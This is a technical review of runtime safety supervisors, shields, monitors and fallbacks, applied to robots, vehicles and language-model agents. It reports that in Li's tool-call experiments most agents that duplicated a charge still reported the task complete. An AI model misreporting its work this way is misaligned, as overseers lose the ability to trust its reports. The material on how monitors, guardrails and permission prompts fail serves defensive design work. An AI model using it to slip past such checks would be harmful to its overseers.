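For the car, with α(h) equal to h per second, the constraint limits acceleration to b(h/v − 1). At 20 m/s, the filter does not restrict the policy until the car is 72 m from the wall. At 60 m it allows no acceleration, at 50 m it requires half braking, and at 40 m it requires full braking. A steeper α makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly. These figures assume continuous control, so a filter that acts at intervals needs extra margin to cover the time between decisions.

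The hard part is finding an h for which a permitted action always exists. If the brakes are too weak to satisfy the constraint, the calculation has no solution when one is most needed. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for this case.

Sources differ on how smoothly these filters work. Hobbs and colleagues say that gradual correction eliminates the jerky alternation of switching. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) lists jerky control as a weakness of filters, because small fluctuations near the boundary can turn the constraint on and off repeatedly. Both can be right, since a filter that is smooth in theory may still act jerkily when its measurements are noisy.

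The supervisor can also blend the two controllers' commands, giving the fallback more weight as the system gets closer to danger. This makes the transition smooth but is hard to prove safe. If the policy steers left around a tree and the fallback steers right, the blended command can steer the vehicle straight into the tree.

### Giving control back

In early versions of Simplex, a controller that proposed an unrecoverable action stayed disabled until a person turned it back on. This is reasonable if the controller is faulty, but if a good controller makes an occasional mistake, the system needlessly runs on the fallback for the rest of its mission.

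Giving control back to the policy as soon as the forward condition is false causes repeated switching. The fallback moves the system just inside the safe boundary, the policy drives it back toward the boundary, and the supervisor takes over again. Maderbacher and colleagues saw this in a simulation of two connected water tanks. One controller pumped water in at a constant high rate, so control switched rapidly back and forth with the tanks nearly full. The tanks never overflowed, but on real equipment such switching wears out valves and motors, and in a car it would be unpleasant for passengers.

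The usual remedy is to make the condition for returning control to the learned policy stricter than the condition for taking it away. Phan and colleagues propose two versions. The supervisor can simulate the learned policy for some time ahead and return control only if the policy wouldn't trigger another takeover in that time, or it can wait until the system is a set distance from the switching boundary.

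A small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s used the distance rule. At that speed, the supervisor took over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle. It returned control only when the nearest obstacle was at least 0.81 m away, which guaranteed the policy at least four steps before another takeover. Damare and colleagues use a similar rule, returning control when the barrier function h is large enough to last several periods at its current rate of change. The F-16 system holds its recovery maneuver until the aircraft is clear of the ground.

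The choice of reverse condition affects performance but not safety, as long as the supervisor applies the forward condition whenever the policy is in control. A poor choice leads to too many switches or too much time on the fallback.

### Retraining after a takeover

If the policy doesn't change, it will probably make the same mistake the next time it reaches a similar state. Phan and colleagues therefore retrain it while the fallback is in control. The policy continues to propose actions, but the supervisor only simulates them. Each proposal becomes a training example, with a large penalty if the action would have been unrecoverable.

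Without the penalty, a policy may never learn to avoid the mistakes that the supervisor corrects during training. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained neural networks to balance a pendulum. For some networks, they replaced every unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and trained on the replacement. When these networks ran without the supervisor, they proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 steps on average. Networks that were penalized for the unrecoverable actions they proposed in training completed all 1,000 runs without proposing one.

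For the rover, the researchers ran 10,000 trips through a field of obstacles, and the supervisor took over in 456 of them. The policy received about 71,000 training updates during these takeovers. The researchers then ran the old and new versions from the same 1,000 starting points. The new version proposed an unrecoverable action on 8 trips, down from 100, and reached the target on 970, up from 865. Giving the original policy three million more steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because few of those steps covered the situations in which it failed.

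The artificial pancreas improved even more, although the researchers had deliberately undertrained its network. The supervisor took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

Retraining the policy makes takeovers rarer, but the safety proof doesn't depend on it. Retraining also can't correct errors in the supervisor's model. The penalty applies only to actions that the supervisor predicts to be unrecoverable, so it doesn't discourage dangerous actions that the model wrongly classifies as safe.

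### Switching early or late

A supervisor that takes over early loses some of the policy's performance, and people may stop tolerating it. The F-16 system's requirements rank "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report one pilot's view that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single false recovery.

To decide how late an automatic recovery system should act, engineers in a 1995 study had pilots fly toward the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the engineers chose a limit of 1.5 seconds. If a recovery starts with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, an alert pilot would already have pulled up, so the recovery doesn't count as a nuisance. The trade-off is different for elevator doors, because an unnecessary reopening delays passengers by a few seconds, while failing to detect someone could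 injure them.

Better fallbacks let the supervisor wait longer before taking over, without taking more risk. Jäger and colleagues designed a supervisor with several fallbacks for a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its planned path. The supervisor allows an action if at least one fallback could recover from the result. During a recovery, it can change to a faster fallback once that one is also safe. It never changes back to a slower one during the same recovery, so it can't alternate endlessly between them.

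One study used two versions of the same path-following controller, a slower one with a larger recoverable region and a faster one with a smaller region. A separate region was computed for each range of path curvature before the robot ran, because a sharp bend makes recovery harder. This took about 100 minutes per controller. While the robot was driving, the supervisor needed only the regions for the curves just ahead, and each decision took 0.03 milliseconds on average.

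In an idealized simulation, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for three seconds in each of 1,000 runs. The supervisor looked ahead one 0.05-second step, and the robot always stayed within 1 m of the path. With both fallbacks available, the robot drifted 0.44 m on average before the supervisor took over, compared with 0.41 m with only the slower fallback and 0.39 m with only the faster one.

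When the supervisor looked only one step ahead, the real robot strayed as far as 11.4 m from its path because the model left out wheel slip and motor delays. Looking ten steps ahead kept the robot within the limit with either fallback alone, but the two together, which had done best in simulation, still broke the limit on two of the three test circles. Every configuration stayed within the limit only at 15 steps, or 0.75 seconds, where the largest deviation was 0.68 m.

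This is strong evidence for switching earlier than the theory requires. But the researchers found the 15-step horizon by trial, so the proof doesn't cover it. A different surface or a heavier load might need a longer horizon.

Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, measured the same trade-off with a minimal-change filter on simulated race cars. Their filter requires

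h(next) − h(now) ≥ −γ h(now)

so the car may use up at most a fraction γ of its remaining margin in one step. A cautious filter used γ = 0.08 and a permissive one used γ = 0.55. Each drove 60 laps on a normal surface and 60 on a slippery one that the filter knew nothing about.

| Filter | Crashes, normal surface | Lap time, normal surface | Crashes, slippery surface | Lap time, slippery surface |
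|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | no completed laps |
| Cautious | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted to the policy's confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

Caution prevented ten crashes when the model was wrong, but when the model was right it prevented none and added a second to each lap. The last filter became more cautious when the policy's camera-like laser scans looked unfamiliar, and on each surface it did as well as the better fixed filter. It could not detect the slippery surface, though. It worked because the unfamiliar corners were also where grip mattered most, so a slippery stretch of familiar track might not have triggered any extra caution.

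### What a software agent's environment lacks

Engineers developed these designs for machines whose motion they can describe with equations. Each design needs some combination of the following:

| Design | Model of how actions change the state | Distance to failure | Bound on change per period | Fallback verified in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precomputed region | yes, mainly beforehand | no | if the supervisor can't see the action | yes |
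| Reachability while running | yes, at every check | no | no, if the model covers all uncertainty | yes |
| Barrier function with switching | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stored backup plan | yes, at every check | no | no | no |
| Minimal-change filter | yes | yes | to allow for time between checks | not always |

An agent that works with files, accounts and other people usually has no complete model of this kind. A supervisor can often predict what a command will do to a folder by running it on a copy, but it can't use this method to predict how a customer will respond to an email or what another company's payment system will do.

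Often there is also no measure of distance to failure. A car 50 m from a wall is safer than one 45 m away, but there is no comparable measure of how close an agent is to emailing the wrong person. Making the smallest possible change to a dangerous command also loses its meaning, because the command closest to it in spelling may be just as dangerous. A misplaced space can turn a command that deletes one folder into one that deletes everything the agent has access to.

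That example also shows why change per step has no natural bound. Physics limits how much a car's speed can change in half a second, but a single database command can alter one record or ten million. Engineers can impose a limit, however, and some quantities do measure the distance to failure. Suppose an agent has a budget of $1,000 and can make up to five purchases of at most $100 each between checks. The supervisor has to take over when less than $500 remains, for the same reason that it has to stop the car at 56.6 m. If it checks each purchase beforehand, it can let the agent spend the whole budget.

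Checking beforehand is easier for an agent than for a car, because the car keeps moving while the supervisor computes. An agent that has to wait for approval before each tool call can't use up its margin while it waits. This advantage disappears if one approved call starts a script that runs for an hour, because the decision period is then an hour long. Other people and programs may also change the files while the agent waits.

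The stored backup plan looks the easiest to adapt, since it needs neither a distance to failure nor a bound on change. It still requires predicting where the plan leads, and the plan has to end in a state where the system can safely remain. A drone can reach such a state by landing, but an agent that has promised a customer a refund by Friday can't simply stop and do nothing.

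## Shields: computing the permitted actions in advance

A shield needs only a finite model that lists the states, the actions available in each state and the possible results of each action. An engineer can write such a model even when there is no equation of motion. For a refund promised by Friday, the states are pending, paid and overdue. Before the agent starts, a computer uses the model to find the safe actions for every state, and the supervisor looks them up while the agent runs.

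### A game against the environment

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes this computation as a game between two players. The agent picks an action, and the environment picks one of the action's possible results. The environment stands for everything the agent doesn't control, such as wind, hardware faults and other people. The agent loses if the game ever reaches an unsafe state. The calculation leaves out how likely each result is and treats the environment as always picking the worst one.

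The computer solves the game backward:

1. Mark every unsafe state as dangerous.
2. Mark any other state as dangerous if every action available there has at least one possible result that is already marked.
3. Repeat step 2 until a pass marks nothing new.
4. In each unmarked state, permit an action only if all its possible results are unmarked.

Game theorists call the unmarked states the winning region. It is the viability kernel of the finite model, assuming worst-case behavior by the environment. Every state in it has at least one permitted action, because otherwise step 2 would have marked it. The computing time grows linearly with the size of the model.

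Engineers don't have to design a separate fallback for a shield, because any permitted action can serve as one. The safety proof then depends even more on the model, because it uses the model to justify the fallback as well as the check.

### A database agent

Suppose an agent looks after a database and sometimes runs a migration, which restructures the stored data and can destroy it if something goes wrong. The model has four states:

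- **S:** a current snapshot exists, so the agent can restore the data.
- **N:** there is no current snapshot.
- **D:** a migration is scheduled without a snapshot, and nobody can cancel it.
- **L:** data is lost.

| State | Action | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| S | read, or take a snapshot | S |
| S | write | N, because the snapshot is now out of date |
| S | schedule migration | N if it succeeds, S if it fails and the agent restores the data |
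| N | read or write | N |
| N | take a snapshot | S, or N if the snapshot fails |
| N | schedule migration | D |
| D | take a snapshot | S or N, or L if the migration starts first and fails |
| D | anything else | D, N or L |

Only L is unsafe. The first pass marks D, because every action there could end in L, although nothing is lost yet. N and S stay unmarked because the agent can always read, which leaves the database in the same state. The second pass marks nothing new, so the winning region is S and N. The shield therefore forbids "schedule migration" in N and permits it in S. An agent in N can still run its migration if it takes a snapshot first.

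Checking only whether the next action breaks a rule would be too late, as with the car and the wall, because scheduling from N leads to D, where no safe action is left.

Small changes to the model can greatly change what the shield permits. If the agent could always cancel a migration before it started, D would have a safe action and the shield would permit scheduling from N. But canceling would then be the only permitted action in D, so the migration would never run.

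Suppose a colleague can also schedule a migration at any time. Whatever the agent does in N, the colleague might move the database to D, so the second pass marks N. In S, the colleague's migration might succeed and leave the snapshot out of date, which leads to N, so the third pass marks S. No safe state remains, so no shield exists. Könighofer and colleagues advise lowering the safety requirement in such cases, if possible. Here engineers could also change the system, for example by making the migration tool refuse to run without a current snapshot.

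### Rules that depend on the past

Shields began as a way to correct the outputs of conventional control systems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximize reward. One of its examples is a 100-liter hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. After the inlet valve opens or closes, the valve must stay that way for at least three seconds to limit wear.

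The valve rule depends on how long ago the valve last moved, so the water level alone isn't enough to decide whether an action is safe. The researchers wrote the rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "next". Software can translate such rules into a small state machine that tracks the time since the valve last moved. Combining that machine with a model of the water gave a game with 602 states.

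The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 liters. This limit follows from the game rather than from an explicit rule, because an open valve must stay open for three seconds and can let in up to two liters a second.

The model of the tank could be incomplete. It gave only the ranges of the inflow and outflow, while the agent learned from experience how the water level affected the heater's energy use. But the model has to be conservative, meaning it includes everything the real tank might do. If the tank does something the model rules out, the construction counts the game as won and guarantees nothing from then on.

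Alshiekh and colleagues also assume that the probability of each outcome depends only on the current state and action, and that the learning agent can observe the shield's state as well as the environment's. Then learning methods that would eventually find the best policy without a shield will eventually find the best policy that the shield permits.

### Before or after the policy

A shield placed before the policy gives it a list of safe actions to choose from. For the database agent in state N, the shield would remove the migration tool from that list. The policy still makes the final choice, but it has to be able to work with a changing list.

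A shield placed after the policy checks each action the policy chooses and replaces it if it is unsafe. This works even if the policy has already been trained without the shield. The replacement is less arbitrary if the policy ranks several actions and the shield picks the highest-ranked safe one.

When the shield replaces an agent's proposed action during training, the designer has to decide which action should get the credit. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest either punishing the rejected proposal or giving it the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe proposals, as happened in Phan and colleagues' pendulum experiments. Neither option guarantees a policy that is safe on its own, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

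The 2017 experiments covered two grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game *Seaquest* and the water tank. Each shield with a reported computing time took two seconds or less to compute. The shielded agents broke no rules and performed at least as well as the unshielded ones, and in most cases they learned faster. In *Seaquest*, the shield forced the submarine to surface before its oxygen ran out, without affecting how well the agent learned.

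These were favorable conditions. The grid-world models were exact, and the *Seaquest* shield read the oxygen level directly from the simulator, while the agent saw only the screen. A shield for a real system would have to estimate such quantities, which a later section covers.

### Accepting a small risk

A worst-case game can rule out almost every action. If a drone's model allows for any gust of wind at any time, for example, there may be no route between two buildings that counts as safe. A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if the agent could still keep the risk of reaching an unsafe state below a chosen limit over a fixed number of steps.

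The wind experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows how allowing some risk can help. In each grid cell, the wind had a 5 percent chance of pushing a delivery drone off course. The shield limited risk to 0, 3 or 5 percent over 20 steps. With a limit of zero, the drone had to take a long detour around a building. With either of the other limits, it could fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls, and it learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or the zero-risk shield.

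But the limit applies separately to each decision, so the total risk can exceed it. Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which the risk over four steps must not exceed 10 percent. Action A is safe, and action B fails 10 percent of the time. The shield permits B at the first step because the agent could choose A from then on. If B succeeds, the shield permits it again for the same reason. An agent that chooses B at every step has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent, chance of failing. A shield could instead keep a running total of the risks already taken, but such designs tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

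### Rules that no monitor can enforce

Some rules cannot be enforced even with a perfect model. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and can only halt it. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done but no information about what it will do next. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A program breaks such a rule at a definite step, and nothing it does later can repair the violation.

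"Never send a message after reading a file" is a safety property. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file and halt the program if it then tries to send a message. "Every customer who pays is eventually served" is not a safety property. After a payment, the monitor can block every action by the seller except serving the customer, but the customer still goes unserved if the seller does nothing.

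A monitor can enforce more rules if it can hold actions back and add its own. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, give the example of a market where anyone who takes apples must pay for them. If a monitor that can only halt lets a buyer take apples, the buyer may never pay, but if it halts the buyer, it may stop an honest purchase. An edit automaton can hold back the buyer's attempt to take apples until the buyer pays, then let both actions through.

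*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), a later paper by the same researchers, shows that this method can also enforce some rules that aren't safety properties on programs that run forever. One such rule is that any program that does anything must eventually carry out an audit. The monitor enforces it by holding back all the program's actions until the audit happens.

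Holding back an action works only if the program can continue without the action's real result. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply, because no reply will come unless the email is sent.

### Events a monitor can only observe

Schneider noted that some safety properties are unenforceable too. One example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource, because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned this observation into an exact test for enforceability. It divides events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe, such as clock ticks.

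Two of their examples show the difference. A monitor can enforce the rule "no login for three time units after a failure", because it can block logins. It can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because what breaks this rule is a clock tick. In general, a halting monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold:

- Every violation becomes unavoidable at an event that the monitor can prevent.
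- A computer can decide whether what has happened so far is still compatible with the rule.
- A system that has done nothing yet complies.

The promised refund fails the first condition because the Friday deadline still passes if a supervisor stops the agent on Thursday. The supervisor could enforce the deadline only if its fallback could pay the refund itself.

In another example from Basin and colleagues, a system must recover from a failure by undoing all its recent actions in reverse order before it does anything else. A monitor can enforce this rule if it can prevent failures, but not if it can only observe them, because a second failure may interrupt the undoing.

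The database shield overcomes a similar obstacle. A failed migration loses data, and a monitor can observe the failure but not prevent it. Solving the game backward from that failure identifies the last action the supervisor can still block, which is scheduling the migration without a snapshot. The shield therefore enforces a stricter rule than "never lose data" and blocks some migrations that would have succeeded.

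### The cost of a finite model

Each fact the model tracks multiplies the number of states. If a database has 30 tables and the model records only whether each one has a current snapshot, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. With 40 tables, there are about a trillion. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods can handle billions of states, but warn that real applications may need far more.

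Engineers can shrink a model by leaving out facts that don't affect safety, such as a drone's destination. They can also split the model into smaller ones. For example, each of the 30 tables could have its own four-state shield, and the agent could run a migration only if the shields for all the affected tables permitted it. Reading is always permitted in S and N, so the combined shields would always leave the agent at least one action.

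Faster computers don't correct errors in a shield's world model. Könighofer and colleagues state that a shield's guarantees are "always relative to the world model" and that a shield can't protect against a danger the model omits. For example, a drone whose shield keeps it out of every state marked "collision" can still hit a power line that its camera doesn't recognize.

Much of what language-model agents do has no agreed finite model to start from. A shell, the program that runs typed commands, can start any other program, including one the agent has just written. A button on a web page does whatever the site's owner has programmed it to do, and the owner can change that at any time. The effect of an email depends on who reads it. Even Schneider's simple rule about files and messages requires a complete list of the ways to send a message, some of them "buried deep within the bowels" of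 the system.

A conservative model of a shell would have to allow almost any command to lead to almost any result, so the algorithm would mark nearly every state as dangerous. Leaving out the unlikely results would make the shield usable, but its guarantee would not cover those results.

Engineers can build a finite model more easily if they restrict the agent's tools. An agent that can only read, write, take snapshots and schedule migrations may fit the table above, if each tool does only what its row describes. But that agent can't do the open-ended work that people give agents a shell to do.

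## The safe fallback

A delivery drone that steers by camera may run into weather that its training images didn't include. If its fallback is simply to descend, it may come down in a tree or on a road. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, use this example to argue that engineers shouldn't assume a "catch-all" fallback, one that works wherever the supervisor triggers it. The third premise of the safety proof is a weaker assumption, that the fallback works from every state the supervisor classifies as recoverable.

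### What a fallback must satisfy

In practice, the premise comes down to four requirements:

1. It works from every state where the supervisor may call it. If the drone can only descend vertically, the supervisor has to keep it above places where it can land.
2. It needs nothing that may have failed. If the supervisor grounds the drone because the camera is unreliable, the drone can't use the camera to find a clear spot.
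3. It finishes in time. A landing site one minute away is no use to a drone with 30 seconds of battery left.
4. It ends somewhere the system can stay. Hovering is safe only until the battery runs out.

Sinha and colleagues build the second requirement into their definition of a "recovery set", the states where the system can stay safe using only the measurements still available after the failure. A drone sitting in a field with its motors off is in this set because it needs no obstacle detector. While the camera works, the controller keeps two plans at every step, one for the delivery and one that reaches the recovery set within a fixed number of steps without the camera. It changes the delivery route only as much as needed to keep the second plan available.

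A simulation of an aircraft that taxis by camera shows why the fallback needs its own inputs. The vision network had trained on clear mornings. When rain began 20 seconds into each run, the network's position estimates went wrong at once, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs. A fallback that steered by the same network would have relied on the same wrong estimates.

### Stopping on the road

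Standards for automated vehicles call the end point of a fallback a minimal risk condition. A typical example is being parked on the shoulder. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, define a valid fallback maneuver formally. With C as the constraint set and M as the set of minimal-risk states, there must be a finite time T such that

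x(t) is in C for 0 ≤ t ≤ T, and x(t) is in M for every t ≥ T

The vehicle must therefore stay safe during the maneuver as well as at the end. According to the review, a fail-safe maneuver may itself cause a collision if other road users don't behave as modeled.

A maneuver can also do harm when the vehicle has misjudged its situation. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and braked to a stop. The car then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, according to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended the company's driverless permits after the crash. Staying stopped would have been safer, but the software had not detected where she was.

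Stopping caused a different problem on December 20, 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights across the same city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of driverless Waymo cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes send a request for confirmation first, and these requests piled up and the slow replies added to the congestion. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo eventually told the whole fleet to pull over and park.

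Some of the robotaxis were blocking one another. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent. Testing one car at a time wouldn't reveal this problem, because it arises when many cars use the same fallback at once. Software agents can fail in the same way. If a cloud outage interrupts a thousand agents and each falls back to paging the on-call engineer, the engineer gets a thousand pages.

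### Fallbacks for a software agent

An agent that works with files and accounts has five main candidates:

| Fallback | Safe case | Unsafe case |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the action | Someone asks the agent to delete the customer database | A website's security certificate expires tonight and the supervisor blocks its renewal |
| Stop the run | The agent has only read files so far | The agent has taken money from one account and not yet paid it into the other |
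| Hand over to a person | A contract is ready to send and isn't due until next week | At 3 a.m. the agent finds that a billing program is charging customers twice |
| Run a simpler program | The agent proposes a strange stock order, so a script repeats last week's | The script relies on the same wrong stock count as the agent |
| Return to a checkpoint | Only the agent has changed the folder since the last copy | Colleagues have saved their own work there since |

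Refusing blocks one action and leaves the agent running, while stopping ends the run. Both leave things as they are, so they are safe only when doing nothing is safe. Doing nothing is unsafe for the website, which will become unreachable for many visitors if nobody acts.

A simpler program is the fallback closest to the 747's control laws, because it continues the task. It needs inputs and credentials that still work when the agent's fail. Returning to a checkpoint restores only what the checkpoint recorded, and a later section covers how much that is.

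Stopping is especially risky halfway through a job. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to remove an old configuration and then activate its replacement. If a supervisor stops the agent between the two steps, neither configuration is active. A supervisor that can only stop the agent must therefore decide before the first step whether to allow both. Engineers may also be able to reorder the job so that the agent activates the replacement before removing the old configuration.

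Zhu and colleagues compared stopping with other fallbacks in 37 simulated cases, most of them interrupted jobs. Stopping at once caused no new violations, but it ended in provably safe completion in only two cases, both already complete at the start. Four policies that could also query, wait, retry, undo steps or hand over each reached provably safe completion in 28 cases, again without causing new violations. The researchers wrote the cases, so the figures don't show how often stopping fails in real use.

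### When a tool call times out

Suppose an agent asks a billing service to charge a customer and gets no reply. The request may never have arrived, it may have gone through with the reply lost, or it may still be on its way. Retrying charges the customer twice if the first request went through or is still on its way, and stopping leaves the bill unpaid if it never arrived. The agent can't tell which of these happened, so it can't be sure that either fallback is safe.

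The natural remedy is to check the customer's account before retrying. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that such checks substantially reduce duplicate actions. But Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't always prevent them:

1. If the request never arrived, the agent can finish the job only by sending it again. Suppose it always does so within some time T.
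2. Now suppose the original request is still on its way and takes effect later than T.
3. Until the charge shows up in the account, every check gives the same result in both cases, so the agent sends the request again in both.
4. In the second case, the original request then goes through as well, and the customer pays twice.

Waiting solves the problem only if the agent knows the longest possible delay, and few services state one.

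Li measured how often agents duplicated an action in 25,930 runs with nine models and six simulated services. The strongest models did so in 0.5 percent of runs when only the reply was lost, but in 56 percent when the request was still on its way. Among the runs with late requests, all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying created a duplicate. Nearly all had waited longer than the known lag in the service's records, but not longer than the request's own delay, which was unknown. In 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete.

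The strongest models created fewer duplicates on services where they had no way to check (13 percent) than where they could check (around 30 percent). When they could check, they trusted a record that was out of date, whereas when they couldn't, they usually asked a simulated human operator, who could see what had really happened and answered after 15 minutes.

A better fallback is to retry with an idempotency key, a label that the agent attaches to its request. The service carries out requests with the same key at most once, so retrying is safe in all three cases. When Li changed the services so that every action accepted a key, duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it for the retry.

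Whether a model reuses the right key can depend on how the keys are labelled. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) listed an unsuitable key alongside the valid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the unsuitable key was called an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when it was called a "Candidate recovery key". Having the supervisor attach the keys is therefore safer. But the supervisor can't add keys to a service that doesn't support them, and Zhu and colleagues point out that a retry is no longer protected once its key expires.

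Without a valid key, the supervisor can keep a list of every situation that fits the evidence and block any action that would cause a violation in any of them. Zhu and colleagues tested two small language models under such a check. It blocked all 317 unsafe actions the models proposed, but the models safely completed only 9 of 58 tasks. When a planning program recommended each next step, they completed 30. The check needs a complete model of what each service might do. Undoing a step doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the undo request can also time out.

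### Learning a fallback that recovers

AI developers call a filter on a model's inputs or outputs a guardrail, and most guardrails can only block. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained one that also proposes a safe alternative. It is a language model with about a billion parameters that takes a text description of the situation as input. They trained it by reinforcement learning in simulators to score each action by the value V introduced with the safety proof. The score is the smaller of the margin ℓ just after the action and the expected V from there on. As before, the supervisor allows an action with a positive score and otherwise substitutes the highest-scoring one. One network serves as both monitor and fallback, and it can supervise different agents. But its scores are learned estimates that nobody has verified, so the safety proof doesn't apply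 to it.

In the main test, a simulated car had to get past two obstacles without leaving the road. It always moved at 10 m/s, and every half second the driver chose to steer left, right or straight on. The researchers first let each candidate fallback drive the whole way:

| Driver | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, given the car's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
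| One-step training, correct actions from the exact-state driver | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| The guardrail, reading text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step training, actions judged by a language model | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

The guardrail performed about eight percentage points worse when it worked from text instead of the exact state. Its advantage over GPT-5 is weaker evidence about today's models, which are much stronger.

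The researchers then used these drivers as fallbacks for weaker language models. They paired the 81.9 percent driver with a monitor trained only to predict whether the next step would cause a crash. Although the fallback was good, success hardly improved over having no supervisor because the monitor switched to it too late. The car travels 5 m per step and, with a turning radius of 12 m, can move only about 1 m sideways in that distance. The full guardrail did better because its monitor predicted further ahead and was trained together with its fallback.

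That monitor had a different fault. It often judged actions safe when the guardrail's own fallback would fail to keep the car safe afterward. The researchers compared its prediction for each proposed action with what happened when the fallback took over. The monitor was right for 99 percent of the actions after which the fallback could keep the car safe, but for only 56 percent of those after which it would fail (a true negative rate of 0.56).

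Yet the same monitor agreed almost perfectly with the exact-state version on whether any steering could still prevent a crash. In the terms of the safety proof, it had learned the viability kernel and used it as the recoverable set. The two are the same only for a perfect fallback, and this one was weaker. A monitor trained on its own fallback's failures would have to intervene earlier, but its predictions of recovery would be more reliable.

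Pandya and colleagues also tested the one-step monitor with stopping as its only fallback. The simulated car could only steer, not stop, so the simulation ended whenever the monitor raised an alarm. This version therefore had the lowest failure rate of all, but its success rate was no higher than without a guardrail. Comparing only failure rates would have favored this design even though it had no working fallback.

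A second task was closer to ordinary agent work. The guardrail had to bring a shopping cart under a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. In one run, an unsupervised model started with seven items costing $469.89. The last column gives the lowest total it could still have reached by checkout:

| Item removed | Cart total | Removals left | Lowest total still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
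| none | $469.89 | 5 | $31.46 |
| $68.50 | $401.39 | 4 | $31.46 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | 3 | $31.46 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | 2 | $50.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | 1 | $118.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | 0 | $118.98 |

Every removal lowered the total, but after the third, the lowest total still achievable was 99 cents over budget. A monitor that checked only whether the total was falling would not have detected the problem.

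The guardrail met the budget for seven of the eight starting carts. GPT-4o, with no special training, also met it for seven, and three small models each met it for four or five. With only eight carts, this is weak evidence that the guardrail's training helped.

A fallback that works through other people also depends on their cooperation. In a third task, the guardrail could only advise a simulated human driver. Its advice raised the driver's success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 percent. But a driver who listened only to urgent advice still failed in 57.1 percent of runs, even though the researchers had given the guardrail the correct steering choice.

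### A person as the fallback

Handing control to a person, a common answer to these difficulties, has to meet the same four requirements as any other fallback. Sinha and colleagues criticize earlier designs for assuming that such a handover is always safe. The first requirement is time, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long the person takes to acknowledge the request, how long they take to gain competent control, and what the agent does in the meantime. A handover needs its own fallback to keep the system safe during that delay. An agent drafting a contract can safely wait, whereas the Waymo cars had to wait in traffic.

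The delay also grows with the number of requests. Suppose ten operators each answer two requests a minute, and an outage raises demand from 10 requests a minute to 40. The backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after 15 minutes 300 requests are waiting and a new one takes another 15 minutes to reach an operator. Average response times from quiet days would not predict this delay.

People also get used to approving requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier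 blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to support making the classifier the default. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual.

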